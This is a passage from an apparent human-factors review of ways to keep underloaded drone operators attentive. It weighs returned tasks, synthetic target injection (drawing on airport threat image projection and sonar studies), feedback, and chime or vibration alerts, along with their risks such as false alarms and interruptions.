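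The software needs the separate workload components because it can't choose a suitable task from the overall score alone. Suppose an operator's visual workload is high and her speech workload is almost zero. Her overall score might indicate underload, but giving her images to review would overload her visually. A spoken status report would be a better choice. If her visual workload is low too, the software could hand target identification back to her.

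Heard, Fortune and Adams tested SAHRTA on a version of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which one person handles several cockpit-like tasks at once, and overall performance improved. The result supports adapting to workload in general, but it doesn't show that adding tasks helps a bored drone operator. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, also combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's workload. Neither classification can by itself show that the operator is about to miss something.

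A simple version of such a system can easily end up giving the operator a task and taking it away repeatedly. Suppose the software returns a task whenever utilization drops below 10 percent and removes it whenever utilization rises above 10 percent. If the operator is at 8 percent and the task adds 6 points, receiving it puts her at 14 percent, so the software takes it away and she drops back to 8 percent. This cycle could continue for the whole shift.

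Two separate utilization limits keep the software from repeatedly handing a task to the operator and taking it away again. If the software hands the task back below 10 percent utilization but takes it away only above 20, an operator who has the task keeps it at 14 percent. The gap between the limits has to be larger than the load the task adds. The software should also average utilization over several minutes, so that one chat message doesn't look like a change in workload, and it should leave the task with the operator for a minimum period unless a drone needs help.

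A neater solution is to count only the work the operator would have had anyway. Her mission work stays at 8 percent with or without the returned task, so having the task back doesn't change the number that triggered its return. A log of interface activity allows this because the software can record which tasks it added. A score based on heart rate or pupil size reflects everything she is doing, so it needs the two limits.

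A fixed schedule for returning tasks may be good enough to begin with. In the 1996 experiment, returning an automated task for ten minutes at a set time improved monitoring without any measurement of the individual. A designer could hand back target identification for ten minutes in every quiet hour and see whether operators catch more of the classifier's errors. Sensors would be worth adding if the fixed schedule helped some operators and burdened others.

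### When to take the work away

The software should stop added work as soon as the mission needs the operator. If it waits for her workload score to rise, she will already be dealing with the emergency and the extra task together. A drone's request for help, a weather warning or an approaching aircraft is an earlier signal. When one arrives, the software should hold back new questions, clear side work from the screen and save whatever she was doing.

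Taking back a returned task needs more care than removing a secondary one, because the returned task still has to be done. If the automation has been working on it in the background, it can take over immediately. If the automation has to start from scratch, letting the operator finish a ten-second identification may be safer than leaving a half-processed target with nobody responsible for it. The display should show clearly who has the task. Otherwise the operator may think the automation is identifying targets when it is waiting for her answer.

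This protection works only for problems the software can detect. If the drone's sensors miss a person on the ground, no alarm will clear the quiz from the screen. The more a mission depends on the operator to spot what the software can't, the less side work designers should give her, especially visual tasks. For such missions, the safest option to try first is a short decision attached to each real event. The next is brief spoken questions in quiet periods.

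None of these experiments handed a task back to a drone operator who had too little to do. The scheduled tasks did not help in the surveillance-video tests, which come closest to the job. Anyone who adopts quizzes or returned tasks because of the driving and cockpit results will be using methods that have not been properly tested on drone operators.

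## Injecting synthetic events

A synthetic event gives the operator extra work in the display she should be watching, whereas quizzes and reports take her attention away from the drones, at least briefly. The software might draw a false truck into the video or show a false battery warning, and she has to notice it and respond as she would to a real one. Garvey, Taylor and Newlin were studying artificial signals in 1959, and many airports now use such signals every day.

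The airport version is threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. According to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), a security officer, or screener, who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, she has to inspect the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff check the bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that alerts screeners if they haven't found the projected item within a set time.

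A drone display could follow the same steps. The software would insert a synthetic truck, wait for the operator to mark it, then tell her it was synthetic and remove it before her mark reached anyone else. It would then have to let her look again, because the synthetic truck might have covered a real one or drawn her attention away from one elsewhere. Since live video moves on, unlike a still baggage image, the software would have to replay the last few seconds.

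### Why people stop reporting rare targets

An operator who knows that targets are rare has good reason to doubt a faint shape on the screen. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, takes from the psychologist Donald Broadbent a formula for how much evidence an ideal observer would need before reporting one:

β = (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of events that are targets, and β is a likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence would be if the shape were a target than if it weren't. The formula assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If 2 percent of events are targets, the observer should report a target only when the ratio is at least 49. If 10 percent are targets, a ratio of 9 is enough.

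Suppose an operator checks 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets, and her sensitivity (d′) is 2. Adding 89 synthetic targets raises the share of targets from 2 to 10 percent. An ideal observer with her eyesight would then get these results:

| | No synthetic targets | 89 synthetic targets |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio required | 49 | 9 |
| Real targets caught, out of 20 | 3 | 9 |
| False alarms, out of 980 harmless objects | 2 | 18 |
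| Synthetic targets caught | – | 41 |

The operator catches nearly three times as many real targets, a gain of six, but also raises about 16 more false alarms. Her ability to tell targets from non-targets does not improve.

Adding synthetic targets leaves real ones as rare as before. An ideal observer who could recognise the synthetic targets would ignore them and go back to requiring a ratio of 49 for everything else. Synthetic targets therefore help with the rarity problem only if the operator can't tell them from real ones.

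In theory, a designer could get the same effect without synthetic targets by making misses count for more. If a miss is about five and a half times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio at 2 percent falls from 49 to 9. The experiments Reece reviews had mixed results on whether this works on people. Levine made observers more cautious by raising the penalty for both kinds of error, but Williges and Guralnick found that payoffs had no significant effect, and Williges found that signal frequency did have one. Guralnick's incentive was a $25 bonus for the top scorer, which Reece thinks would motivate only very competitive people.

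Observers usually don't know the signal probability p, so they estimate it from the signals they notice. Baker, an early vigilance researcher, described this as a vicious circle. An observer who misses a signal concludes that signals are rarer than they are, becomes more cautious about reporting them, and misses more. Synthetic events could break the circle, especially if the software points out the ones the observer missed.

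Reece cites a result that fits Broadbent's account badly. In Simpson's experiment, more than half of all events were signals, which should have made people more willing to report them as the session went on, but they became more cautious instead. The rarity of signals is probably only one reason why people stop reporting them.

### Forty extra signals an hour

Reece describes a 1964 experiment by Wilkinson in which people listened to tones against background noise for an hour at a time and had to tell half-second tones from slightly shorter ones. Wilkinson added 40 artificial signals to some sessions. Some people heard artificial signals identical to the real ones and got full, partial or no feedback. Others heard artificial signals that were noticeably longer, and always got full feedback.

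Both kinds of artificial signal improved detection of the real ones, and people detected more with feedback than without it. Baker's vicious circle could explain why feedback helped, since people who miss artificial signals and never find out have no reason to think signals have become more common.

On a live mission, software can't give feedback on real targets that it hasn't found itself. It can give feedback on synthetic events because it has a record of where it put them.

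People also made more false reports when Wilkinson added artificial signals, and Reece reports the conclusion that they had become less strict about what they counted as a signal. So some of the improvement probably came from people being more willing to report, and hit rates alone can't show how much.

A later two-hour experiment with 82 university students matched the worked example above, with real signals making up 2 percent of events and artificial ones 8 percent. Artificial signals identical to the real ones significantly increased detection. Feedback significantly affected the number of false alarms.

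### Sonar operators

Sonar monitoring is closer to drone supervision than laboratory tone detection is. Operators watch for hours for weak or brief signals and usually never find out what they missed. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) reports four experiments that injected artificial signals into the display and gave participants feedback on their performance. Participants detected targets markedly faster in all four, and the advantage generally grew the longer they had been on watch. A fifth experiment, with trained sonar operators and prototype displays for an advanced system, confirmed the benefits.

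Mackie and colleagues also looked at why it worked. People needed less evidence before reporting a target, as the rarity account predicts, but they also detected targets more efficiently and spent significantly more time looking at the search display. The higher number of signals did not fully explain the improvement. For drone designers, these results are more encouraging than a lower reporting threshold alone would be, because operators who read their phones between decisions need a reason to look back at the display.

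False alarms rose modestly, which Mackie and colleagues considered tolerable given how much faster people found targets. People also quickly recognised most of their false alarms and reported them as mistakes. A drone operator can correct a false alarm in the same way if she has time to zoom in or send a drone back for another look, but not if her report immediately triggers an irreversible action.

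### Artificial signals that made no difference

The US Army got a less encouraging result. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments on National Guard trainees, who watched a ring of 20 red lamps light up one after another and pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light. In one experiment, 80 trainees watched for more than two hours, with 12 real signals an hour. Two groups also had to respond to false visual signals, one group 6 times an hour and the other 12. A third had to switch off a loud tone 6 times an hour. None of these three groups detected significantly more real signals than the group with no added signals, and they tended to do slightly worse.

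The false visual signal was an indicator light in the middle of the ring. It looked nothing like a failing lamp, so trainees could respond to it without following the lamps. A drone designer would make the same mistake by using a flashing box in the corner of the screen as a synthetic event.

Reece got a better result with artificial signals that people had to examine. Thirty students watched lines appear on a screen for an hour and pressed a button when one was slightly longer than the standard 3 centimetres. For ten of them, Reece added eight artificial lines in the second half-hour, each 2 millimetres longer than a real signal. These students had to look carefully at the artificial lines to know not to press the button.

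Detection fell significantly over the hour in the group with no added signals, but not in the group with artificial lines or in a third group that got extra real signals. The experiment was small, with only four real signals per quarter-hour in the first two groups, and Reece tested each group's decline separately instead of comparing the groups. Still, the results suggest that an artificial event can help even if the operator doesn't respond to it, provided the operator has to inspect it to rule it out.

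Adding more synthetic events may not improve performance further. Reece cites an experiment by Budin in which a few artificial signals kept performance stable, while a large number worsened the decline in performance. In another experiment, by Baker and O'Hanlon, a reference display appeared beside the main one for short periods, and average detection did not differ significantly between the groups that saw it and the group that didn't.

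The studies also suggest simpler remedies. In another of Reece's experiments, people who could distinguish the lines 90 percent of the time before the session showed no significant decline during it, while people at 75 percent declined steeply. Making real targets easier to see may therefore reduce the need for synthetic ones. Bergum and Lehr found that ten-minute rest breaks significantly improved detection, as did occasional visits from a lieutenant colonel or master sergeant who pointed out misses.

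### What feedback adds

Bergum and Lehr also tested feedback on its own. A green light came on when trainees caught a signal and a red one when they missed it. One group got this feedback for every signal, another for half of them and a third for none. Detection was best with full feedback and worst with none, but the differences were not significant, and no benefit carried over to a later session without feedback.

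Feedback might help by telling people how they are doing or by motivating them. Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, tried to separate these two effects. Participants watched two-digit numbers for half an hour and pressed a key when the digits differed by no more than one. One group saw the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" and their response time in milliseconds. Another saw a happy face for a hit and an angry one for an error. Two groups got neutral responses, either the word "Saved" or an expressionless face, and a control group got no response.

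Only the group that got detailed information responded significantly faster than the control group. No kind of feedback significantly affected accuracy. These results don't quite support Diaz and Hancock's conclusion that feedback works mainly through information. The informed group was not significantly faster than the group that saw happy and angry faces, and it was also the only group that saw its response times.

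The 119 people in the analysis also improved over the half-hour, with more hits and fewer false alarms, so there was no decline for feedback to prevent. An earlier review that Diaz and Hancock cite is more useful to a designer. It found that feedback on accuracy tends to make people more accurate but slower, while feedback on speed tends to do the opposite. An operator who has to identify targets correctly should therefore get feedback on her accuracy, but probably not on her speed.

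### What airports have learned

Airports usually project false items into 1 to 4 percent of bags. They hope to counter the effect of rarity and to motivate screeners with feedback they would otherwise rarely get. They also use the results to decide which screeners need more training.

Projection doesn't completely prevent the vigilance decrement. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 responses to projected items by 1,482 screeners at a European airport. Screeners typically look at X-rays for only about 20 minutes before switching to another task. Even so, they detected fewer items as the session went on, and the decline was steeper when they had more bags to check per minute.

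Time on task had a small effect. An increase of one standard deviation lowered the odds of detection by about 2.5 percent, while working in a quiet room away from the checkpoint raised them by about 11 percent. Every screener in the data worked with projection, so Latscha and colleagues can't show how steeply detection would have declined without it.

Buser and colleagues provide the best evidence that performance on synthetic events reflects performance on real ones. They analysed about 1.2 million projected items shown to 728 screeners over four years at another airport, where the target rate was 2.9 percent. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who were one standard deviation better at finding projected items had about one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test.

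That makes projection a useful test of who is good at the job, but not necessarily a way to make anyone better at it. Maguire and Dunn wrote a US test plan for checked-baggage screening to find out whether projection improves and maintains bomb detection. An airport could test this by comparing covert-test results at checkpoints with and without projection. Testing it with drone operators would require the same comparison, using real vehicles or people placed in the search area.

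### Making synthetic events realistic

None of these experiments gave synthetic events to people supervising drones, so designers have to extrapolate from studies of sonar, baggage screening and laboratory displays. Realism is the first priority, because the rarity effect disappears if operators can tell which events are synthetic.

Airports insert fake threats into X-ray images of baggage, and have struggled for years to make them realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a representative sample of images from an airport's own system and judged that 34 percent contained a visible artefact, an unrealistic scenario or both. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie in plain view on top of a small purse.

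Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could start looking for artefacts instead of weapons. In drone video, an artefact might be a truck with no shadow, or one that looks sharper than the road beneath it. An operator who learned these signs would score well on synthetic targets without getting better at finding real ones, and her supervisor would not notice the problem.

Familiarity causes the same problem even when the images are perfect. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, each type of X-ray machine had about 1,000 stored images, which showed only about 250 items from four angles each. An average screener who worked there all four years would have seen each item on each type of machine four or five times. Hit rates on projected items rose over that period, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from familiarity.

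Before using a set of synthetic targets, a designer can mix them with real recordings and ask experienced operators to pick out the fakes. The usual sensitivity measure, d′, shows how well the operators can tell the two apart. If they label 69 percent of the fakes and 31 percent of the real targets as synthetic, d′ is about 1, and the fakes need more work. A good set would bring d′ close to zero. The test is worth repeating after a few months, since operators will have had time to learn the signs of a fake.

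### How often, and when

A designer can easily set synthetic events as a percentage of bags, because bags arrive one at a time. Continuous video has no obvious unit to count, so a designer will probably have to choose a number of events per hour. Wilkinson's rate of 40 an hour would be far too high for most drone work, because an operator who took 15 seconds over each synthetic event would spend ten minutes of every hour on them.

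Six synthetic targets an hour would take only a minute and a half of the operator's time. But if a real target appears once every four hours, 24 of every 25 targets would be synthetic. Raising the rate makes the operator expect targets more, but it also makes any target she finds more likely to be fake. Nobody can calculate the best compromise from the existing experiments. A designer could start with a few an hour and increase the rate only if operators then catch more real targets in covert tests.

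A low rate of synthetic events also limits what a supervisor can learn about one operator. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected items per screener gave scores reliable enough for a rough comparison, provided the items were hard enough. Scores used for decisions with consequences for individual screeners required more than 200 items on average. At six events an hour, an operator would have to watch for nearly 17 hours to see 100 events and more than 33 hours to see 200.

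The timing should be hard to predict. If synthetic events came exactly every ten minutes, an operator could safely ignore the screen for nine of them. A minimum gap between events has a similar effect. In an experiment by McGrath and Harabedian that Reece describes, people learned how signals were spaced and adjusted their attention accordingly. When long gaps were as common as short ones, they became more likely to detect a signal the longer they had waited for it, but when nearly half the gaps were under a minute, they became less likely to detect it as the wait grew.

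If the gaps between synthetic events are exponentially distributed, the operator can't use the time since the last one to predict the next. With an average gap of ten minutes, the chance of a synthetic event in the next minute is always 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent. Some events will come close together, and the software should hold one back if a drone needs help. But if it holds back every event whenever the operator is busy, she may learn that events at busy times are real and that those at quiet times are probably fake.

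The location and type of synthetic events also need to vary. If synthetic trucks appear only on roads, operators will focus on roads. If every synthetic event is a truck, they may get better at finding trucks but no better at noticing a drone drifting off course.

Operators also carry expectations over from training. Reece describes experiments by Colquhoun and Baddeley in which people practised with either frequent or rare signals, then did a longer session with either frequent or rare signals. Detection declined most when the signal rate changed between practice and the session. Training with a synthetic target every minute could therefore worsen detection on a real shift, and switching injection off halfway through a shift might do the same.

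Novices may be the wrong people to test an injection scheme on. In Reece's first experiment, the groups with no increase in signals got worse during each of the first three daily sessions but not in the fourth or fifth. A designer who tests injection on beginners for one afternoon might be correcting a decline that would have disappeared after a week's practice anyway.

### Whether to tell operators

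At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners knew that projection was used to monitor their performance. Drone operators should know about it too. It wouldn't stay secret for long, since operators would learn of it the first time they were told an event was synthetic, and an operator who discovers that her display has been showing her fake events without her knowledge may start doubting real warnings. But she shouldn't know whether a particular event is synthetic until she has answered or missed it.

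Other people need to know that an event is synthetic before the operator does. If an operator radios a colleague about a suspicious vehicle before marking it on the screen, the colleague may redirect a patrol towards a vehicle that doesn't exist. The mission commander should be able to see every active synthetic event, and operators should mark a target before telling anyone about it. Marking the target first delays the operator's report, so this rule suits missions in which a few seconds don't matter.

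Using the scores to discipline operators would also encourage them to protect themselves by reporting everything, if only misses counted against them. Airports rarely have good false-alarm figures for projection systems like the one Buser and colleagues studied, because many of the bags screeners reject contain ordinary forbidden liquids or laptops that passengers should have taken out. A drone system could get better figures by recording every object the operator marks and having someone check a sample afterwards.

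### Real events dismissed as tests

An operator who has seen 24 fakes for every real target may assume that the next one is fake too. This affects whether she responds only if she thinks she can safely ignore a fake. The interface should therefore require the same response to every event, with no button for "probably a test". Missing a synthetic event should also have some consequence, even if only a message, so that operators don't get into the habit of ignoring fakes.

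The moment after a screener responds is riskier. Buser and colleagues warn that if screeners only ever encounter projected threats, they may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projected item. The report is true, but it doesn't mean the bag is safe, because the item the screener noticed might be a real bomb.

False alarms make this mistake more tempting. In the worked example, the operator made 68 reports with injection. Forty-one were of synthetic targets, which the software removed, and only nine of the other 27 were of real targets. Without injection, she made five reports, and about two-thirds of them were right. With injection, she would therefore learn that even the objects that stay on the screen are usually false alarms.

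"This object is really there. Check it" would be a better message than "No test item present", which sounds like an all-clear, because it makes the next step clear. The software can identify the objects it inserted, so it can truthfully show this message for any other object in the camera image. For a battery warning, which could come from a faulty sensor, the message should say only that the warning is not a test.

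Covert tests also remind operators that some targets are real. Buser and colleagues think frequent covert tests raise screeners' expectation of a real threat. A drone team could occasionally park a real vehicle in the search area. This is expensive and won't work over hostile territory, but even a few tests a month would show operators objects that don't vanish when they mark them.

### Keeping synthetic targets away from weapons

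If a drone is armed, someone might fire at a synthetic target, and the missile could hit people at those coordinates. The safest rule is not to inject targets while anyone could release a weapon.

If a designer allows injection on an armed mission, the synthetic target should exist only in the operator's display, never in the shared map or the targeting computer, where another person or program could pick it up without the label marking it as synthetic. The software should reveal that the target is synthetic as soon as the operator marks it, well before the step of approving a launch. The weapon system should accept a target only if the drone's own sensors have recorded it, so that a failure in the injection software leads to a refused command instead of a launch.

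The same principle applies to synthetic faults. An operator who responds to a false battery warning by ordering a landing could land a working drone in a field. The software has to intercept that order. If it loses its connection to the drone or can't distinguish synthetic events from real ones, it should stop injecting them and clear any that are still on the screen.

These measures can't stop frequent synthetic targets from making people readier to report a target. That is useful when reporting means asking for a closer look, but if the report is that a vehicle is hostile, a false alarm labels a civilian as hostile. In the worked example, the ideal observer went from 2 false alarms to 18 with no change in its ability to tell targets from non-targets. An operator who has spent weeks correctly identifying synthetic enemies might make the same shift with real civilian vehicles.

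A designer can reduce this risk by injecting civilian vehicles too. If 2 percent of real vehicles are hostile, 2 percent of synthetic ones should be too. The operator then has more vehicles to find and identify, which gives her a reason to keep watching the video. The share of hostile vehicles doesn't change, so she should need the same evidence as before to call one hostile. The injections therefore counter the effect of rarity on her search for vehicles, but not on her decisions about which are hostile. With so few synthetic enemies, the scheme would also reveal little about how well she recognises hostile vehicles, which a simulator could test without putting anyone at risk.

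## Prompting attention with variable-rate alerts

An alert prompts the operator to look at the display without adding anything to it. The software plays a chime or vibrates a belt, and she glances at her drones and decides whether to act. Unlike a synthetic event, an alert calls for no set response, and nobody can mistake it for a real target. It also needn't raise utilization, because the log of interface activity doesn't record a glance when she finds nothing wrong.

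An alert can draw an operator's attention from her phone back to the video, but it can do less for an operator who is already searching. Unlike synthetic targets, alerts don't make targets seem more common, so they give her no reason to report a faint shape more readily. A designer also can't tell whether she looked at the video after an alert unless a camera or eye tracker records her gaze.

### Doorbell chimes in four-hour missions

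Mkrtchyan and colleagues got the idea for alerts from the second-best performer in Hart's study, who kept turning back to his drones during a political debate. They thought software could prompt other people to switch their attention in the same way. In 2012 they reported a test on nine students, seven men and two women, who each supervised four vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days. Only one session had chimes, and the researchers varied whether it came first or second.

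The students had to find six targets, half of them hostile. As in Hart's missions, they worked in groups of three with plenty of distractions available, and the top scorer won a gift card. Each student received $400.

Each alert was a set of four chimes, like a doorbell, that lasted about three seconds. The alert rate rose and fell in a regular wave over the session. The researchers fixed this schedule in advance, so the timing did not depend on what the student was doing or whether a vehicle needed help.

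The missions required the students to use the interface for only 2.1 percent of the time, but they used it for 14.6 percent. The chimes didn't change this significantly, which is fine because they weren't meant to add work. But they also made no significant difference to attention or to the scores for finding targets and destroying hostile ones, though scores tended to be lower with the chimes.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues think the chimes failed because most students were already paying attention and were distracted only 12 percent of the time on average. The chimes confused some students, who couldn't see why the software was prompting them when they had already been using the interface for a while.

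Alerts on any preset schedule sound whether or not the operator is distracted. A chime every five minutes would sound 48 times in four hours. If an operator is distracted 12 percent of the time, about 42 of those chimes will interrupt her while she is already watching her drones, and only six can help. If she were distracted as often as Hart's average participant, 21 could help.

The experiment therefore reveals little about bored operators, and Mkrtchyan and colleagues call for repeating it with people who find it hard to sustain attention. Experience may also matter. The students gave the mission their undivided attention 64 percent of the time on average, but only 58 percent in their second session. Several said they knew the interface by then and didn't need to monitor it as much. People who hardly need alerts in their first eight hours might therefore need them after a month.

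### Did the chimes help the most distracted student?

Mkrtchyan and colleagues still conclude that alerts can be useful for operators who are distracted for a considerable time. They base this on one student, who was distracted 31 percent of the time. He was the only one who looked at the display significantly more when chimes were more frequent, and he scored above the group average in the session with chimes.

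But his own score was lower with the chimes than without them. He improved only relative to the group, whose average also fell. For example, if the group averaged 3.2 points without chimes and 2.6 with them, while he scored 3.0 and 2.8, he would have moved from below average to above average even though his score dropped. At best, the chimes in this example harmed him less than the others.

He heard the chimes in his first session, so inexperience may have lowered his score and hidden any benefit from them. With only one session of each kind, we can't separate the effect of the chimes from the effect of practice.

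The link between his attention and the chimes is also weak evidence, because the researchers tested for one in all nine students. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37

The one positive result came from the most distracted student, which is suggestive because a chance result would have come from him only one time in nine. But the researchers had hypothesized that chimes would help operators in general, and they singled him out after seeing the results.

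The 37 percent may even be too low. A student absorbed in a book at ten past two is probably still absorbed at quarter past, so successive measurements of his attention are not independent. If attention and the chime rate both change slowly, they can line up by accident more often than a standard test assumes. One check would be to compare his attention in the session without chimes with the schedule of chimes he didn't hear. If the two matched about as well as in the session with chimes, the chimes probably weren't responsible.

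Mkrtchyan and colleagues also point out that this student divided his attention much like the debater who inspired the design. Their figures for the debater conflict with Hart's, which match the student slightly more closely.

Operators with similar totals can have different habits, though. The debater kept turning back to his drones without any prompt. Each time, the woman he was arguing with could have used the break to check her own mission, but she looked at her laptop instead. An interruption gives people a chance to look at their drones, but they may not take it.

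### Vibrating belts

A Canadian defence project tried vibration instead of sound. *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators* (Aghaei, Burns and Morita, 2011) reports the first phase, with 98 people at the University of Waterloo. Half listened to short bursts of noise and half watched a bar flash on a screen. They had to press a button whenever the noise or bar was shorter than usual, as it was in 10 of every 400 signals.

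The task lasted 40 minutes. After 30 minutes, some people took a five-minute break, some began to feel vibrations from a belt around the waist, and the rest carried on. Everyone then did the last ten minutes.

Detection fell over the first half-hour in every group. The vibrations did not significantly improve it, while the break significantly improved detection of the sounds but not of the bars. An earlier pilot study with 32 people had been more promising for vibration, but *Sustained Attention in Auditory and Visual Monitoring Tasks* (2015), which made the same comparison with 150 people, also found no benefit. In that experiment, a break restored detection of both sounds and images and reduced workload.

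These vibrations were not much like real alerts. Some people could hardly feel them, and the researchers had told everyone to ignore them. They also came 12 or 28 times a minute, after either 30 or 70 percent of the signals. A stronger, much rarer vibration that meant "look at your drones" might work better.

The participants had also handed over their phones and watches, so there was little to distract them. The experiments therefore tested whether vibration revives tired attention, not whether it brings back someone who is looking elsewhere. This makes the results more relevant to an operator who has been searching infrared video for 40 minutes, but a break looks like a better choice for her than vibration.

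### Chiming only when the operator has looked away

Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest timing alerts according to how the operator is using the interface or to mission events. If the software chimed only when an operator hadn't looked at the display for two minutes, the debater would seldom have heard it, while another of Hart's participants, who slept for nearly half an hour, would have heard it two minutes after closing her eyes.

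The software could misjudge attention if it tracked clicks instead of gaze, because an attentive operator may have no reason to click. When a mission needs only five minutes of work in four hours, long periods without clicks are normal, and a chime after each one would confuse people just as the preset chimes did. An operator may also be clicking on one drone while ignoring the others. An eye tracker can record when the operator last looked at each drone.

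How long an operator may look away should depend on how long a problem can wait. If a drone in trouble can wait three minutes and the operator needs 45 seconds to deal with it, the software should prompt her within two minutes and 15 seconds of her last look. A preset cycle of alerts can guarantee this only if its longest gap is no longer than that, and then it produces many unnecessary chimes when the alerts are most frequent.

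In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019), software highlighted any aircraft that the controller hadn't looked at in the time it took to fly 1.5 nautical miles. The interval therefore depended on the aircraft's speed instead of being fixed. It is about 22 seconds at 250 knots and would be three minutes for a drone at 30 knots.

The highlighting was tested together with other measures. Fourteen professional controllers supervised two 45-minute traffic scenarios. In one, automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, software estimated their vigilance from brain activity and reviewed the automation level every five minutes. When vigilance was low, it handed some tasks back to the controller, turned on the highlighting, asked questions about the traffic and enlarged the area to supervise.

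The average vigilance score rose from 0.42 to 0.51 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, and the share of time at low vigilance fell from 60 to 39 percent. But we can't tell how much of this came from the highlighting rather than the extra work. The researchers also judged the system partly by the score that controlled it, and answering questions and issuing commands could change brain activity without making a controller quicker to notice an unexpected problem.

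### Alerts about a particular problem

Software that has detected a problem can point the operator to it. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues had students supervise five simulated drones that flew in straight lines towards their targets, sometimes through hazardous areas. Twice a second, a model estimated whether the student would fail to steer a drone around a hazard. It used the time left before the drone reached the hazard and the student's eye movements, including how often she looked at irrelevant objects. When the estimated risk was high enough, the hazard flashed blue.

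The first experiment's analysis included 22 students. The correct hazard flashed for one group, and a randomly chosen hazard flashed for the other. Drones were damaged an average of 1.86 times with correct alerts and 3.95 times with misplaced ones. Students looked at 61 percent of the correct alerts but only 25 percent of the misplaced ones. This comparison can't show whether correct alerts are better than none, but Gartenberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such alerts cut errors by more than half.

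The second experiment, with 45 students, tested whether eye tracking was worth using. For one group, the hazard flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed it, wherever the student was looking.

| | Alert as soon as the path crosses a hazard | Alert when the student seems likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Average warning before the drone reaches the hazard | 41 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Average number of times drones suffered damage | 2.70 | 3.77 |
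| Times students saw the problem but did something else first | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Time from looking at the alert to acting | 7.3 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

The difference in damage was not significant, but the kinds of error differed. With early alerts, students more often looked at the problem, turned to something else and didn't return to it in time. With late alerts, they seemed more likely to never notice the problem, though this difference was only marginally significant.

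An underloaded operator has little else to do, so the early alert should suit her better. Gartenberg and colleagues likewise suggest early alerts for simpler tasks that depend on noticing things. But the students in their two experiments were busy throughout ten-minute sessions, so neither experiment tested alerts on someone who had been bored for three hours.

An alert about a particular problem can also discourage unnecessary work. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an experiment in which people remotely supervised automated vehicles. A timer showed how long a vehicle had been stationary, and a visual alert appeared after ten seconds. When the researchers removed the alert, people intervened more often, although the researchers had expected them to miss vehicles that needed help. The researchers think the alert had reassured people that doing nothing could be the right response.

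Similar information might have helped Hart's operators, who kept changing plans that the automation was handling well. A designer would still need to check that operators who intervene less don't also miss the vehicles that need them.

In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) compared an auditory alert with a driving aid for the operator of an unmanned ground vehicle, whose task was visually demanding. The beeps improved performance but also increased effort and time pressure.

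### What a better test would have to show

Operators still need prompts based on inattention even when software alerts them to detected problems, because it can't alert them to a person on the ground whom it has failed to recognise. The prompts work if they help operators find such problems sooner. Counting how often operators look at the display isn't enough to show this, since any chime they obey will increase the count.

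A good test would also separate the effect of the chimes' timing from the effect of the sound itself. One group would hear a chime after looking away for too long. Each person in a second group would be paired with someone in the first and hear chimes at the same times as that partner, regardless of their own behavior. A third group would hear none. If the first group noticed problems sooner than the second, the timing would be worth the cost of an eye tracker. If the first two groups did equally well and both beat the third, a simple timer would be enough. The participants would have to be people who get distracted, or the chimes would again have little to correct.

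The test should run for weeks, because people may start to ignore the chime or to depend on it. An operator who knows that the software will alert her after two minutes has less reason to look up before then. If she used to check her drones every minute and now waits for the alert, she will be slower to notice problems, and she may not look up at all if the eye tracker fails. The researchers should count how often people look up without a prompt, and include some sessions late in the trial with the alerts switched off.

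## Weighing engagement against added errors, and testing a scheme before use

Even a chime that requires only a glance can come at a bad moment. Added work can keep an operator too busy to notice a real event, make her lose her place in another task, or lead her to report things that aren't there. It can also tire her over a long shift and take up time she needs in an emergency. A designer has to weigh these harms against the events a more engaged operator would catch.

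### Losing one's place

Interruptions of a few seconds can cause mistakes in a task with a fixed order of steps. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven simple decisions, with the word UNRAVEL as a reminder of the order. About every six steps, they had to stop and type a few characters. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which students skipped or repeated a step immediately afterwards, and interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled it. The students made the decisions as accurately as usual, so they still knew how to do each step but had forgotten which one came next.

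A drone operator could make the same mistake halfway through a checklist for a forced landing. Short procedures may be safer, since *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* reports that interruptions slowed people down but caused no extra errors in tasks of three or four steps. Timing also matters. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people lost 639 milliseconds when interrupted before the third part of a task, but only about 500 milliseconds when interrupted before the second or fourth. The simplest precaution is to hold added work until the operator has finished her current procedure.

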